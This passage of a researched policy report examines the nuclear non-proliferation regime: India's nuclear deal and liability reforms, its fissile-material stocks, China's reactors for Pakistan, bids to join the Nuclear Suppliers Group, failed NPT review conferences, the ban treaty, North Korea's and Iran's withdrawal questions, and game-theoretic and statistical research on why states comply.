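The main obstacle for American and French companies was India's law on nuclear accidents. In most countries with nuclear power, the company that operates a plant pays for the damage from an accident, whoever caused it, so victims cannot sue a supplier over a reactor it sold decades earlier. India's parliament passed a different rule in 2010, when the 1984 gas leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands, was again in the news. The operator still paid first, but could then recover money from a supplier whose equipment was defective or services were substandard. Mondaq, a legal news site, notes that this right existed even if the contract did not mention it.

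Officials from countries involved in the American and French projects told Hibbs that the most significant obstacle was liability, not India's absence from the NPT. The uranium trade supports their account. The waiver opened the fuel and reactor markets on the same day, and India's status under the treaty was the same for both. But fuel sales, which carry much less risk of a ruinous claim, grew quickly, while reactor sales stalled. Reactors had also become more expensive, and the American and French builders were short of money and capacity. Russia's state-owned supplier could probably bear the legal risk more easily than a private company.

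India's SHANTI Act of December 2025 replaced the 2010 liability law and the Atomic Energy Act of 1962, and ended the government's monopoly on nuclear power, according to Sharma (2026), in *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*. An operator can now recover money from a supplier only if a written contract says so or if someone meant to cause nuclear damage. The law caps what the operator pays, and the government covers compensation above the cap, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains in *SHANTI Act*. Indian taxpayers have therefore taken on much of the risk that foreign suppliers refused.

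Private Indian companies may now own and run reactors, but companies incorporated abroad may not hold a licence, according to MP-IDSA's *SHANTI Act and India's Nuclear Energy Governance Framework*. Foreign companies will therefore have to sell to Indian owners. The Express Tribune's *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology* (2026) reports that draft rules published in August 2026 would admit foreign designs that have already operated elsewhere. The government wants to raise nuclear capacity from 8.78 gigawatts to 100 by 2047. It expects to reach only about 22 by 2032, so most of the target depends on reactors that nobody has yet begun.

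### Did the waiver produce more bombs?

India's arsenal has nearly tripled since the waiver. It had 60 to 70 warheads in 2008, according to the estimates that Glaser and Mian used, and about 190 in January 2026, according to Kristensen and Korda. The figures for India's bomb material come mostly from *Countries*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of arms-control experts.

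| | About 2008 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 60–70 | About 190 |
| Reactors making plutonium for weapons | CIRUS and Dhruva | Dhruva |
| Reactor-grade plutonium outside safeguards | About 6.4 tonnes | 9.9 tonnes, give or take 5.3 |
| Highly enriched uranium, mainly for submarines | At least 0.4 tonnes | 5.7 tonnes, give or take 2 |
| Prototype fast breeder reactor | Due in 2010 | Started in April 2026 |

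The growth in warheads does not require plutonium from power reactors. Glaser and Mian estimated that CIRUS and Dhruva together made about 30 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. At four kilograms per warhead, the amount they assumed for Israel, that is enough for seven or eight warheads a year, and India's arsenal has grown by about seven a year. India shut CIRUS in 2010, as it had promised during the negotiations with Washington, removing more than a quarter of the two reactors' combined power.

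IPFM estimates India's stock of weapon-grade plutonium at about 0.7 tonnes, enough for about 175 warheads on the same assumption. This is limited confirmation of the warhead counts, because analysts partly base those counts on plutonium estimates.

Fuel imports probably made little difference to the weapons reactors, which would have had priority for fuel even without the waiver. During the shortage, India let its power stations run far below capacity, which suggested to Glaser and Mian that military reactors were supplied first.

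A better argument against the waiver concerns the eight power reactors that India kept closed to inspectors. They run on Indian uranium, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that a minister told parliament domestic mines met their needs "adequately". The mines could do so partly because the reactors under safeguards had switched to imported uranium. Used fuel from the closed reactors contains reactor-grade plutonium, which is less suitable for bombs than weapon-grade plutonium, but Glaser and Mian quote the US Department of Energy's view that virtually any mixture of plutonium isotopes can make a nuclear weapon.

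Analysts disagree about whether to count this plutonium. IPFM, in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), does not treat it as directly available for weapons, because India is using it as fuel for its first large breeder reactor. Some Pakistani writers count all of it, and some estimates even include plutonium still inside used fuel. The Carnegie Endowment objected in 2016 that nobody can put plutonium from used fuel in a bomb without separating it first, which Indian plants had struggled to do consistently.

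The breeder makes this dispute more important. Its core burns reactor-grade plutonium, and neutrons from the core turn some of the natural uranium in a surrounding "blanket" into weapon-grade plutonium. Glaser and Mian estimated that the blanket could yield more than 140 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. South Asian Voices (2026), an online magazine on the region's security, calculates that this is enough for 35 warheads a year, about five times the arsenal's recent growth. The reactor started on 6 April 2026, sixteen years late, and inspectors have no access to it.

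The article, which sets out Pakistan's view, argues that the breeder's real purpose is military. It says the reactor's electricity will cost 80 per cent more than power from India's heavy-water reactors, and that India has since found much more uranium of its own. It also cites Anil Kakodkar, a former head of India's atomic energy department, who said India could not put the breeder under safeguards because it had to maintain its minimum deterrent. Kakodkar's remark is good evidence that India wanted to keep the option of using the breeder for military purposes. The cost is weaker evidence of a military purpose, because India planned its breeder programme in the 1950s for energy and governments often persist with expensive projects. India may also need the new plutonium to fuel more breeders.

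The waiver therefore does not explain the warheads India has built so far. It did help India keep its closed power reactors supplied while it accumulated plutonium for the breeder, which Washington had agreed in 2006 could stay outside safeguards. If India starts putting the breeder's plutonium into weapons, the danger that critics warned of in 2008 will have come almost two decades later than they expected.

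Robert Einhorn made a more modest prediction in testimony to Congress in 2006, published by the think tank CSIS. He said the deal left India "complete freedom to continue and expand production" of material for weapons. India is using that freedom to enlarge its enrichment plant at Rattehalli, which inspectors do not visit, and reportedly plans another plutonium reactor as powerful as Dhruva.

### China's reactors for Pakistan

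Construction of four of Pakistan's six Chinese-supplied power reactors began after the 2008 waiver, and a seventh is being built. Pakistan has no waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule on comprehensive safeguards. China says the rule does not apply, because it concluded all the supply agreements before 1992. Many other members of the group have objected, according to Hibbs, but the sales have continued.

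The rule exempts agreements made before 1992, and China promised Pakistan its first reactor at Chashma in 1991. It is hard to believe that this exemption covers the latest reactors. The two near Karachi use a design that Chinese engineers completed about twenty years after the rule took effect. If an old promise of general cooperation can cover them, it can cover any reactor China ever sells to Pakistan. China has not published the agreements, so outsiders cannot check their terms.

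Work on Pakistan's second Chinese reactor began in 2005, before India's waiver, but the waiver made this trade harder to oppose. The governments that objected to China's reading of the rule had themselves set the rule aside for India. China's method also had an advantage over Washington's, because claiming an old exemption meant not having to ask 45 governments for a new one.

In 2010 Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva, Zamir Akram, cited India's waiver as a reason for blocking talks on a ban on producing fissile material. Pakistan might have blocked the talks anyway, because it objected to India's larger stocks.

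Among NPT members, Iran cited India's treatment most pointedly. As early as 2005, Iranian officials complained that Washington was offering nuclear trade to a country outside the treaty while trying to restrict a member's civil programme. The complaint had some force, but India's deal cannot have caused Iran's enrichment programme, which began in the 1980s. No member has left the treaty since the waiver. Critics who expected other countries to copy India underestimated how much a member would lose by trying. India already had nuclear weapons, whereas a member would have to withdraw, build a weapon under threat of sanctions or attack, and then hope for similar treatment.

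### Two applications to the suppliers' group

In May 2016, after calling the Nuclear Suppliers Group an unjust cartel for three decades, India applied to join it. Pakistan applied a week later with China's encouragement. India wanted recognition more than trade, which the waiver already allowed. Membership would probably not have given India the enrichment and reprocessing technology that suppliers withheld.

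In 2001 the group had adopted five factors for judging applicants, including compliance with the NPT or an equivalent regional treaty. Members are supposed to consider these factors, but the text does not explicitly require an applicant to satisfy all of them. France had helped found the group while still outside the NPT, which gave India a precedent.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi lobbied for India's application across the world and raised it with China's president, Xi Jinping. The group did not admit India when it met in Seoul in June 2016. By some accounts China alone stopped it. Sameer Lalwani and Shane Mason of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, wrote that Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland also had reservations, which they felt freer to voice once China's position was clear. Both accounts can be true. Each reluctant government had feared being the last to object in 2008,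 and China gave way. In 2016 China was willing to object alone, so the others did not have to choose between giving in and taking the blame.

Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group and now heads the IAEA, then worked with American officials on criteria that would admit India and could apply to every later applicant, including Pakistan. One government objected to his procedure, and others suspected he had written the criteria to suit India and exclude Pakistan.

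India wants the group to judge it on its own record. Pakistan and China want criteria that apply equally to all countries outside the NPT. India is in a sense asking for an exception, although in 1967 it asked for equal rules, as Pakistan does now. But general criteria would not necessarily help Pakistan. The Khan network would count against it under a test based on past exports, for example.

The group's 48 members admit new ones by consensus, so whichever of India and Pakistan joined first could keep the other out indefinitely. The members could make the first entrant promise not to block the second, but Hibbs points out that this would compromise the consensus rule. They could also admit both at once, but that would tie India's application to Pakistan's, which has less support. Several governments in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific do not want to admit either country yet.

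The same rule protects what India already has. Revoking the waiver would also require consensus, so any one of India's suppliers could prevent it.

The group has made no decision on membership since 2018, and Jordan and Namibia have also applied to join. India was still seeking support from individual members in 2026. Slovakia reaffirmed a "constructive approach" in June, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach*, and Australia repeated its support in July. Neither country could get India admitted while China objected.

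### Has India moved closer to the rules?

India has kept its promises on inspection. It put the last two of the 14 reactors in its separation plan under safeguards on 12 December 2014, according to an IAEA list, and its additional protocol took effect that year. It went beyond the plan in 2017 by placing two new Indian-designed reactors at Kakrapar under safeguards. By April 2026, 16 of its 24 power reactors were under safeguards and running on imported fuel, according to Outlook Business' *India aims to expand nuclear capacity*. Those 16 reactors account for about 73 per cent of the country's nuclear capacity. Srivastava's forecast of about 90 per cent could still come true for power reactors.

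India also joined three other export-control groups between 2016 and 2018, covering missiles, conventional arms and dual-use goods, and chemical and biological materials. This was a large change, because India had regarded such groups as tools for keeping technology from poor countries. The waiver may not be the only cause, since India had begun tightening its export rules before 2008 and by then had technology of its own to protect.

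India's conduct inside those groups has been less reassuring to some members. An official from one supplier government told Hibbs that "India has been difficult", but could not give details because of confidentiality rules. Western governments that had backed India's entry into the missile group also criticised it for agreeing soon afterwards to produce an advanced long-range cruise missile with Russia.

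India's weapons policy has hardly changed. The country still produces plutonium for bombs and has not signed the test-ban treaty, though neither breaks the waiver's terms. Partial admission brought India closer to the rules on exports and on accounting for imported material, but no closer to the rules on what a non-nuclear-weapon state may build.

The suppliers also gave up most of their leverage to ask India for more, because they cannot easily withdraw the trade it already has. They can still offer India a seat in the group, but in 2024 members told Hibbs that India was not pressing them for a quick decision.

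## Three failed review conferences and threats to leave, 1996–2026

In 1996, fourteen months after the treaty became permanent, the International Court of Justice gave its view of what Article VI requires. The UN General Assembly had asked it whether international law ever allows a state to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven, and the court's president cast the deciding vote. The court held that threatening or using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not say whether this was still true when a state's survival was at stake.

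The judges unanimously held that Article VI requires states to conclude disarmament negotiations as well as hold them. On this view, a government that negotiates sincerely for fifty years and keeps its weapons has not met its obligation. But the opinion was advisory, not binding, and it set no deadline. It also gave no way to decide who is at fault when each of the five nuclear-weapon states says it is ready to negotiate and blames the others.

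In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear devices, sought a binding ruling by filing cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, so only those three cases went ahead. The cases against India and Pakistan might have shown whether the duty to negotiate also applies to countries outside the treaty. In 2016 the court dismissed all three, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The president's casting vote again decided the British case. The court has never ruled on whether any country has broken its duty to disarm.

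### Promises made in 2000 and 2010

At the 2000 review conference, the New Agenda Coalition, a group of seven countries without nuclear weapons, bargained directly with the five nuclear-weapon states. The treaty's members then agreed on thirteen practical steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the five to eliminate their arsenals. A review conference cannot amend the treaty, so *The Bomb Wins Again*, by the former IAEA official Tariq Rauf (2026), goes too far in calling such promises legal commitments. A lawyer could still cite them as evidence of how members understand Article VI.

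President George W. Bush's administration stopped supporting several of the steps. The 2005 conference spent more than half its time arguing over its agenda and ended without agreement. Under President Barack Obama, the United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010, and the next month the treaty's members adopted a 64-point action plan. BASIC's *Envisioning Future Pathways for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026) says the plan was meant to advance disarmament.

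One of its points was a request that the five agree on a standard form for reporting on disarmament. They agreed on one in 2013, and Britain used it in its *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference*, but most of the larger promises have not been kept as well.

| Promise | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bring the test-ban treaty into force (2000, 2010) | Not in force; nine states whose ratification it needs are missing, including the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023 |
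| Hold no nuclear tests in the meantime (2000, 2010) | No declared test by any of the five since 1996; the United States accuses China of a secret one in 2020 |
| Negotiate an end to the production of fissile material for weapons, within five years (2000) | No negotiations |
| Preserve the treaty limiting missile defences and bring the START II arms treaty into force (2000) | The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002, and START II never took effect |
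| Reduce American and Russian arsenals (2000, 2010) | Large reductions; no agreed limits since New START expired in February 2026 |
| Hold a conference in 2012 on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction (2010) | Never held |

The promises worked best when they required the nuclear powers only to refrain from something, or when Washington and Moscow both already wanted the result. The test-ban treaty needed the approval of the US Senate, which had rejected it in 1999, and talks on fissile material needed Pakistan's consent. In a working paper published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), a group of non-nuclear-weapon states that includes Japan judged progress on the earlier commitments "inadequate", especially on disarmament.

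### The Middle East conference that never met

The 1995 resolution on the Middle East had no deadline and put nobody in charge. The 2010 plan corrected both faults by calling on the UN Secretary-General, the United States, Russia and Britain to convene a conference of all the states in the region in 2012. They chose a Finnish diplomat, Jaakko Laajava, to prepare it.

The plan still depended on Israel, which had no duty to attend a conference the treaty's members had arranged without it. In November 2012 the United States announced that the conference would not take place that year. Israeli and Arab officials met several times in Switzerland in 2013 and 2014 but could not agree on an agenda. Israel wanted to discuss regional security in general, including conventional weapons, while the Arab states wanted to focus on the zone.

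At the 2015 review conference, Egypt and other Arab states proposed that the Secretary-General call the meeting by March 2016, even if the region's states had not agreed on an agenda. The United States, Britain and Canada refused, and the conference ended without a final document. Israel attended only as an observer without a vote, but the American refusal protected it from the deadline.

The Arab states then went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide. In 2018 the Assembly set up a yearly conference to negotiate a treaty on the zone. The conference had held six sessions by the end of 2025, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Israel and the United States have stayed away. A majority cannot create a useful zone without Israel, the region's only nuclear-armed state.

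Rauf argues that the UN conference does not relieve the NPT's members of responsibility for the 1995 resolution. This matters to Arab governments because the resolution's three sponsors (the United States, Russia and Britain) would be less accountable for it at review conferences if the subject moved entirely to the General Assembly.

### A ban on nuclear weapons for every member

Many states without nuclear weapons concluded that they would have to make new rules without the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people and the environment. In 2016 the UN General Assembly voted to open negotiations on a ban, and on 7 July 2017 the negotiators adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1. The vote against came from the Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part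 in the negotiations, which all nine nuclear-armed states skipped.

The ban treaty applies the same prohibitions to all its members (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, 2026).

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members that may have nuclear weapons | Five, for the time being | None, once a joining state has destroyed its arsenal |
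| Hosting another country's weapons | Lawful on the American reading | Banned |
| Threatening to use nuclear weapons | No rule | Banned |
| Comprehensive safeguards | Only for non-nuclear-weapon states | For every member, after disarmament if it was armed |
| Amendments | A veto for each of the five | A two-thirds majority, with no vetoes |
| Notice before leaving | Three months | Twelve months, and longer if the state is then at war |

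A nuclear-armed state can join the ban treaty in two ways. It can destroy its weapons first and let an international authority verify this afterwards, or it can join while still armed, take the weapons out of service at once and destroy them under a binding plan. In 2022 the members set a ten-year limit for such plans. They would still have to designate an authority to do the checking, which is a serious gap, since no nuclear power would disarm without knowing who would inspect its rivals.

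The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in January 2021. It has 75 parties, and another 26 countries have signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). South Africa and Kazakhstan, which both once had nuclear weapons on their territory, are parties. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined.

The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference took place in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Members adopted a declaration attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also took nine decisions by consensus and agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. But they put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons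 ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Consensus was easier to reach than at NPT conferences, partly because the governments most likely to object have not joined the treaty.

All five nuclear-weapon states oppose the ban treaty, and France has been its harshest critic, according to Rauf. French officials say that it weakens deterrence and endangers Europe. Another common objection is that it is incompatible with the NPT, but countries without nuclear weapons can easily obey both treaties, since the ban treaty keeps their existing safeguards and adds further prohibitions. A stronger criticism is that it has not removed any warheads. Its rules apply equally to all members, but so far every member had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT.

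### How North Korea left

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites where it suspected North Korea was storing nuclear waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium the country had made. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the treaty. It cited American military exercises with South Korea and accused the IAEA of bias.

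The United States opened talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after Washington accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. It argued that it had already given 89 days' notice in 1993 and needed to give only one more day.

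Article X does not provide for saving up notice in this way, and *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026) calls North Korea's withdrawal illegal. But even a fresh notice in January 2003 would have run out by April. Members have never settled the harder question of whether a state that has broken its safeguards agreement may escape the consequences by leaving. If the withdrawal was valid, any country that inspectors catch can use Article X to get out, and if it was invalid, a non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty has an estimated 60 warheads.

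The Security Council did not punish North Korea for withdrawing, and imposed broad sanctions only after the country's first nuclear test, in October 2006. In 2009 the Council affirmed in resolution 1887 that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving the treaty, but the resolution did not change Article X or create an automatic penalty.

### Iran's facilities and the threat to withdraw

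On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The main reason was that Iran had failed for years to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Their strikes hit nuclear facilities at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan that were under IAEA safeguards.

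Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. The NPT does not limit how far a member may enrich uranium under safeguards, but few civilian uses require 60 per cent. After the strikes, inspectors could not verify where much of this material was. In July 2025 Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending inspectors' access until the country's nuclear sites were safe, according to DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026).

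The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026. A month later Malek Shariati, an Iranian member of parliament, introduced a bill to leave the NPT. Flatoff reports that it was to go through "with triple urgency", but parliament was not meeting in person because of the war. The Guardian Council, which can veto legislation, would also have to approve it. The foreign ministry confirmed that members of parliament were discussing withdrawal and repeated that Iran did not want nuclear weapons. Lawmakers submitted another proposal in August, and parliament was still debating an exit in November.

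Analysts interviewed by DW think threatening to leave the treaty is more useful to Iran than leaving would be. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, said other governments would almost certainly see withdrawal as a step towards a bomb or towards keeping that option open. The three months' notice would also give Israel and the United States time to prepare another attack. Leaving could also complicate Russia's work at Iran's Bushehr power station. By staying in the treaty while limiting inspections, Iran keeps other countries uncertain about its intentions.

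In December 2026 Iran remains a party to the treaty, but the IAEA has lost track of its enriched uranium. The dispute has returned to the Security Council, where Iran argues that war made inspections impossible, according to Arete News. Damage and danger can explain an interruption in inspections, but Iran had already failed to account for uranium traces before the attacks.

Iran's complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. The treaty does not forbid attacks on inspected facilities, but a state that accepts inspectors can reasonably expect any dispute to go through the IAEA and the Security Council. Instead, two nuclear-armed states bombed Iran, one of which had never joined the treaty. A government could also notice that North Korea left the treaty, built a bomb and has not suffered a comparable attack. That comparison has limits, since North Korea could already threaten Seoul with conventional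 artillery while it built its arsenal.

### Why the conferences of 2022 and 2026 failed

The pandemic delayed the 2020 review conference until August 2022. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine and occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe. Russia objected to the final draft's references to the plant and was the only country to block agreement.

The next conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026. On the first day the United States objected at length to Iran's nomination as a vice-president, a mostly ceremonial post, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a draft early to allow more time for bargaining. By the last day the draft had shrunk from 13 pages to eight. Viet spoke of four versions, while Flatoff and Kimball count five, probably because they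 include the original.

The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed on much, but Flatoff and Kimball report that they worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists passages that negotiators removed or weakened, including:

- a statement that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean the five may keep nuclear weapons indefinitely
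- criticism of states that modernise or expand their arsenals
- references to a successor to New START and to promises not to use nuclear weapons first
- moratoriums on producing fissile material for weapons
- stronger wording on legally binding security assurances

Not every cut suited all five nuclear-weapon states. China, for example, already promises not to use nuclear weapons first. Negotiators cut other passages over narrower disputes. They dropped paragraphs on North Korea and on the IAEA's safety principles for Zaporizhzhia, apparently because Russia objected. They also dropped a paragraph on American nuclear weapons in allied countries, and wording on artificial intelligence in the command of nuclear forces, which Rauf says only Russia had opposed.

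The final draft called on the five nuclear-weapon states to hold "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control discussions. This was weaker than Article VI, which already obliges them to negotiate. States without nuclear weapons did win some arguments. Despite American opposition, they kept a passage on the need for nuclear-weapon states to ratify the test-ban treaty.

They also came close to a small gain in accountability. Earlier drafts would have required the five to present their disarmament reports in open sessions and discuss them with other members in every review cycle. The last draft limited this to the next cycle and moved it to a "private plenary" (Elbahtimy, 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). Even that would have given other members an agreed occasion to question the five about Article VI.

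By the last day, 22 May, one paragraph was still in brackets, which meant that members had not agreed on it. It expressed concern about countries that violate their safeguards agreements, and ended with the statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused to accept this, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

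The sentence singled out Iran, although Article II already forbids all the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon states to make or acquire nuclear weapons. The word "never" also went further than the treaty, because Article II no longer binds a state that lawfully leaves.

Viet could have put the draft to the conference and made the objectors block it in public. He decided not to, saying he wanted to remain neutral. The United States then proposed saving the part on stronger reviews as a separate decision, and Japan agreed. Russia and China objected, and so did Iran, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The American delegate accused Iran of holding the members "hostage", but Rauf blames both countries.

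Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. That account describes the final hours well, but Rauf thinks the quarrel over Iran only triggered a failure that the nuclear powers had already made likely by refusing to disarm. He quotes an American delegate: "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty."

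The record supports Goodman more on why there was no document, and Rauf more on why so few members missed it. Many states without nuclear weapons disliked the draft but appeared ready to accept it. Elbahtimy, who was there, found "widespread indifference" among the treaty's traditional supporters by the end. All three deadlocks involved a nuclear-weapon state defending itself, an ally or its own military action. Removing regional issues from the agenda would be hard when those states are fighting in the regions concerned.

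### A weaker treaty that few have left

A failed conference does not change anyone's obligations under the treaty. BASIC's *The False Binary* (2026) argues that a final document agreed by consensus is a poor measure of success, since members have used several other outcomes since 1975. The table of promises supports this, because the documents agreed in 2000 and 2010 often failed to change what the nuclear powers did. Elbahtimy calls such reasoning "self-soothing" and argues that a treaty also depends on political authority, which its members weaken when they repeatedly fail to agree on what it is for.

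Members of the treaty have reached agreement in similar conditions before. Chatham House points out that before the 1985 conference, nuclear arsenals were close to their Cold War peak and Israel had bombed an inspected reactor in Iraq. The United States and the Soviet Union still cooperated to reach consensus. Today's difficulty therefore comes less from the number of crises than from the major powers' unwillingness to protect the treaty from them.

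Relations between Washington and Moscow are the clearest sign of decline. New START had limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and when New START expired, the two countries had no agreed limits for the first time since 1972. Russia proposed keeping to the old limits for another year, while the United States wanted talks that included China, which refused. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) says that none of the nuclear-armed states is negotiating limits or reductions.

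Some American allies have also talked more openly about nuclear weapons. President Yoon Suk Yeol said in January 2023 that South Korea might build its own if the threat from North Korea grew, though three months later his government reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. In March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said his country should pursue options related to nuclear weapons, while also discussing protection by France's arsenal. The anti-nuclear campaigner Akira Kawasaki writes in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* (2026) that some people in Japan want to let American nuclear weapons into the country. The NPT would forbid a South Korean or Polish bomb, but it would not clearly forbid Japan from hosting American weapons.

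None of these allies has given notice of withdrawal. In 56 years, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal and carried it out. Iran has stayed in even after two rounds of attacks. Leaving would harm most members far more than a disappointing conference does, because it would alarm their neighbours and risk sanctions and the loss of nuclear fuel supplies.

Counting exits still makes the treaty look healthier than it is. Iran counts as a member although inspectors cannot account for its most sensitive material, and the five nuclear-weapon states remain in good standing without negotiating disarmament. The next review conference is due in 2031, by which time members would have gone at least 21 years without an agreed outcome.

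## What research says about why states accept unequal terms

The traditional view, as H-Diplo/ISSF (2015) summarizes it, is that the treaty has lasted because of its grand bargain. But almost no state has left even though the five nuclear-weapon states have kept their arsenals, so political scientists have used formal models, statistics and archives to look for other explanations. Joseph Nye argued in 1985 that a country could reasonably prefer an unequal treaty for its own safety. Newer research helps show how far governments reason this way and where that reasoning fails.

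### Two rivals and an inspector

An example with invented numbers shows how much a state's outcome depends on what its neighbours do. Two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to build nuclear weapons. Each values being the only one with the bomb at 3, neither having it at 2, both having it at 1, and being the only one without it at 0. In the table, A's value comes first.

| | B abstains | B arms |
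|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose nobody inspects. If B abstains, A gets 3 by arming and 2 by abstaining. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by abstaining. Whatever B does, A does better by arming, and the same is true of B. So both arm and get 1, although both would get 2 if they both abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Inspectors change these payoffs if they discover a weapons programme early enough for the other side to catch up. A cheating state's rival then arms too, so cheating is worth 1 instead of 3, while abstaining is worth 2. Early warning also protects the honest side, which can arm in time and get 1 instead of 0. As long as both sides trust the inspectors, neither has a reason to start a weapons programme.

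The inspectors do not need to catch every cheat. If they catch a cheat with probability p, cheating is worth 3 − 2p on average, which is less than the 2 from complying once p exceeds one half. If sanctions lower the payoff of a caught cheat by a further 1, the inspectors need to catch only slightly more than one in three.

If A and B mainly fear each other, joint abstention is worth 2 to each of them regardless of how many warheads the five nuclear-weapon states have. A government can therefore gain from the treaty even if it thinks the treaty is unfair.

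This reasoning fails when the rival is a recognised nuclear power, as China was for India. The treaty lets China keep its weapons, so India can only go without, for a payoff of 0, or arm, for a payoff of 1. Better inspection does not help, because inspectors would look only for Indian bombs. India would join only if an ally's protection raised the payoff from going without above 1, or if penalties lowered the payoff from arming below 0. West Germany and Japan had such protection, but India sought guarantees in 1967 and got none.

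Because India stayed outside the treaty, joining alone would have let inspectors reassure India about Pakistan while giving Pakistan no such assurance in return. While India was still unarmed, Pakistan was better off arming whatever India did. Once India had the bomb, Pakistan's payoff was 0 if it stayed unarmed and 1 if it armed. Its old offer to sign if India signed fits these payoffs, since joint membership would have been worth 2 to Pakistan. India could not accept the offer without being left unarmed against China, a payoff of 0.

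The example does not fit every country. Egypt ratified the treaty in 1981 although Israel had nuclear weapons and had not joined, and Sweden gave up the option of building nuclear weapons without an ally to protect it.

### Does membership restrain anyone?

Few members have broken the ban, and no more than six were seeking nuclear weapons at any one time. But this is weak evidence that the treaty works, because the countries that signed most readily were those that didn't want a bomb. According to Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008), Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco ratified quickly and would probably have given up the option for much less than the treaty offered. A simple comparison of members with non-members would overstate the treaty's effect, because such countries would have shown restraint anyway.

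Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove this bias in a 2016 article in International Studies Quarterly. They estimated each country's general willingness to accept treaty commitments from its record with other treaties, and accounted for it when comparing members with non-members between 1970 and 2000. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The method's main weakness is that it would miss a government that likes treaties in general but still wants a bomb. Few countries have ever pursued the bomb, so a handful of cases can also sway the result.

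CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that Fuhrmann and Lupu also compiled a table of 13 quantitative studies of the treaty and proliferation, whose results vary. The article asks whether statistics can establish the treaty's effect. One difficulty is that the treaty may also restrain countries that never joined, by keeping their neighbours unarmed. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate its effect.

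CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. That is an achievement, though North Korea separated plutonium as a member and tested a bomb after announcing its withdrawal.

In *Signing Away the Bomb*, Jeffrey Kaplow tries to explain why the treaty has nearly universal membership and high compliance even though it lacks many features of effective institutions, according to William & Mary's *Professor Kaplow Publishes New Book*. The treaty has no court to settle disputes, for example, and no automatic penalties. In an earlier paper, Kaplow (2014) argued that states comply when others have a good record of complying, and found strong support for this in data on violations. The same logic applies to the two rivals, since each benefits from abstaining only if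 the other abstains too. But the link may not be causal, because a tense period could produce both a bad record and new violations.

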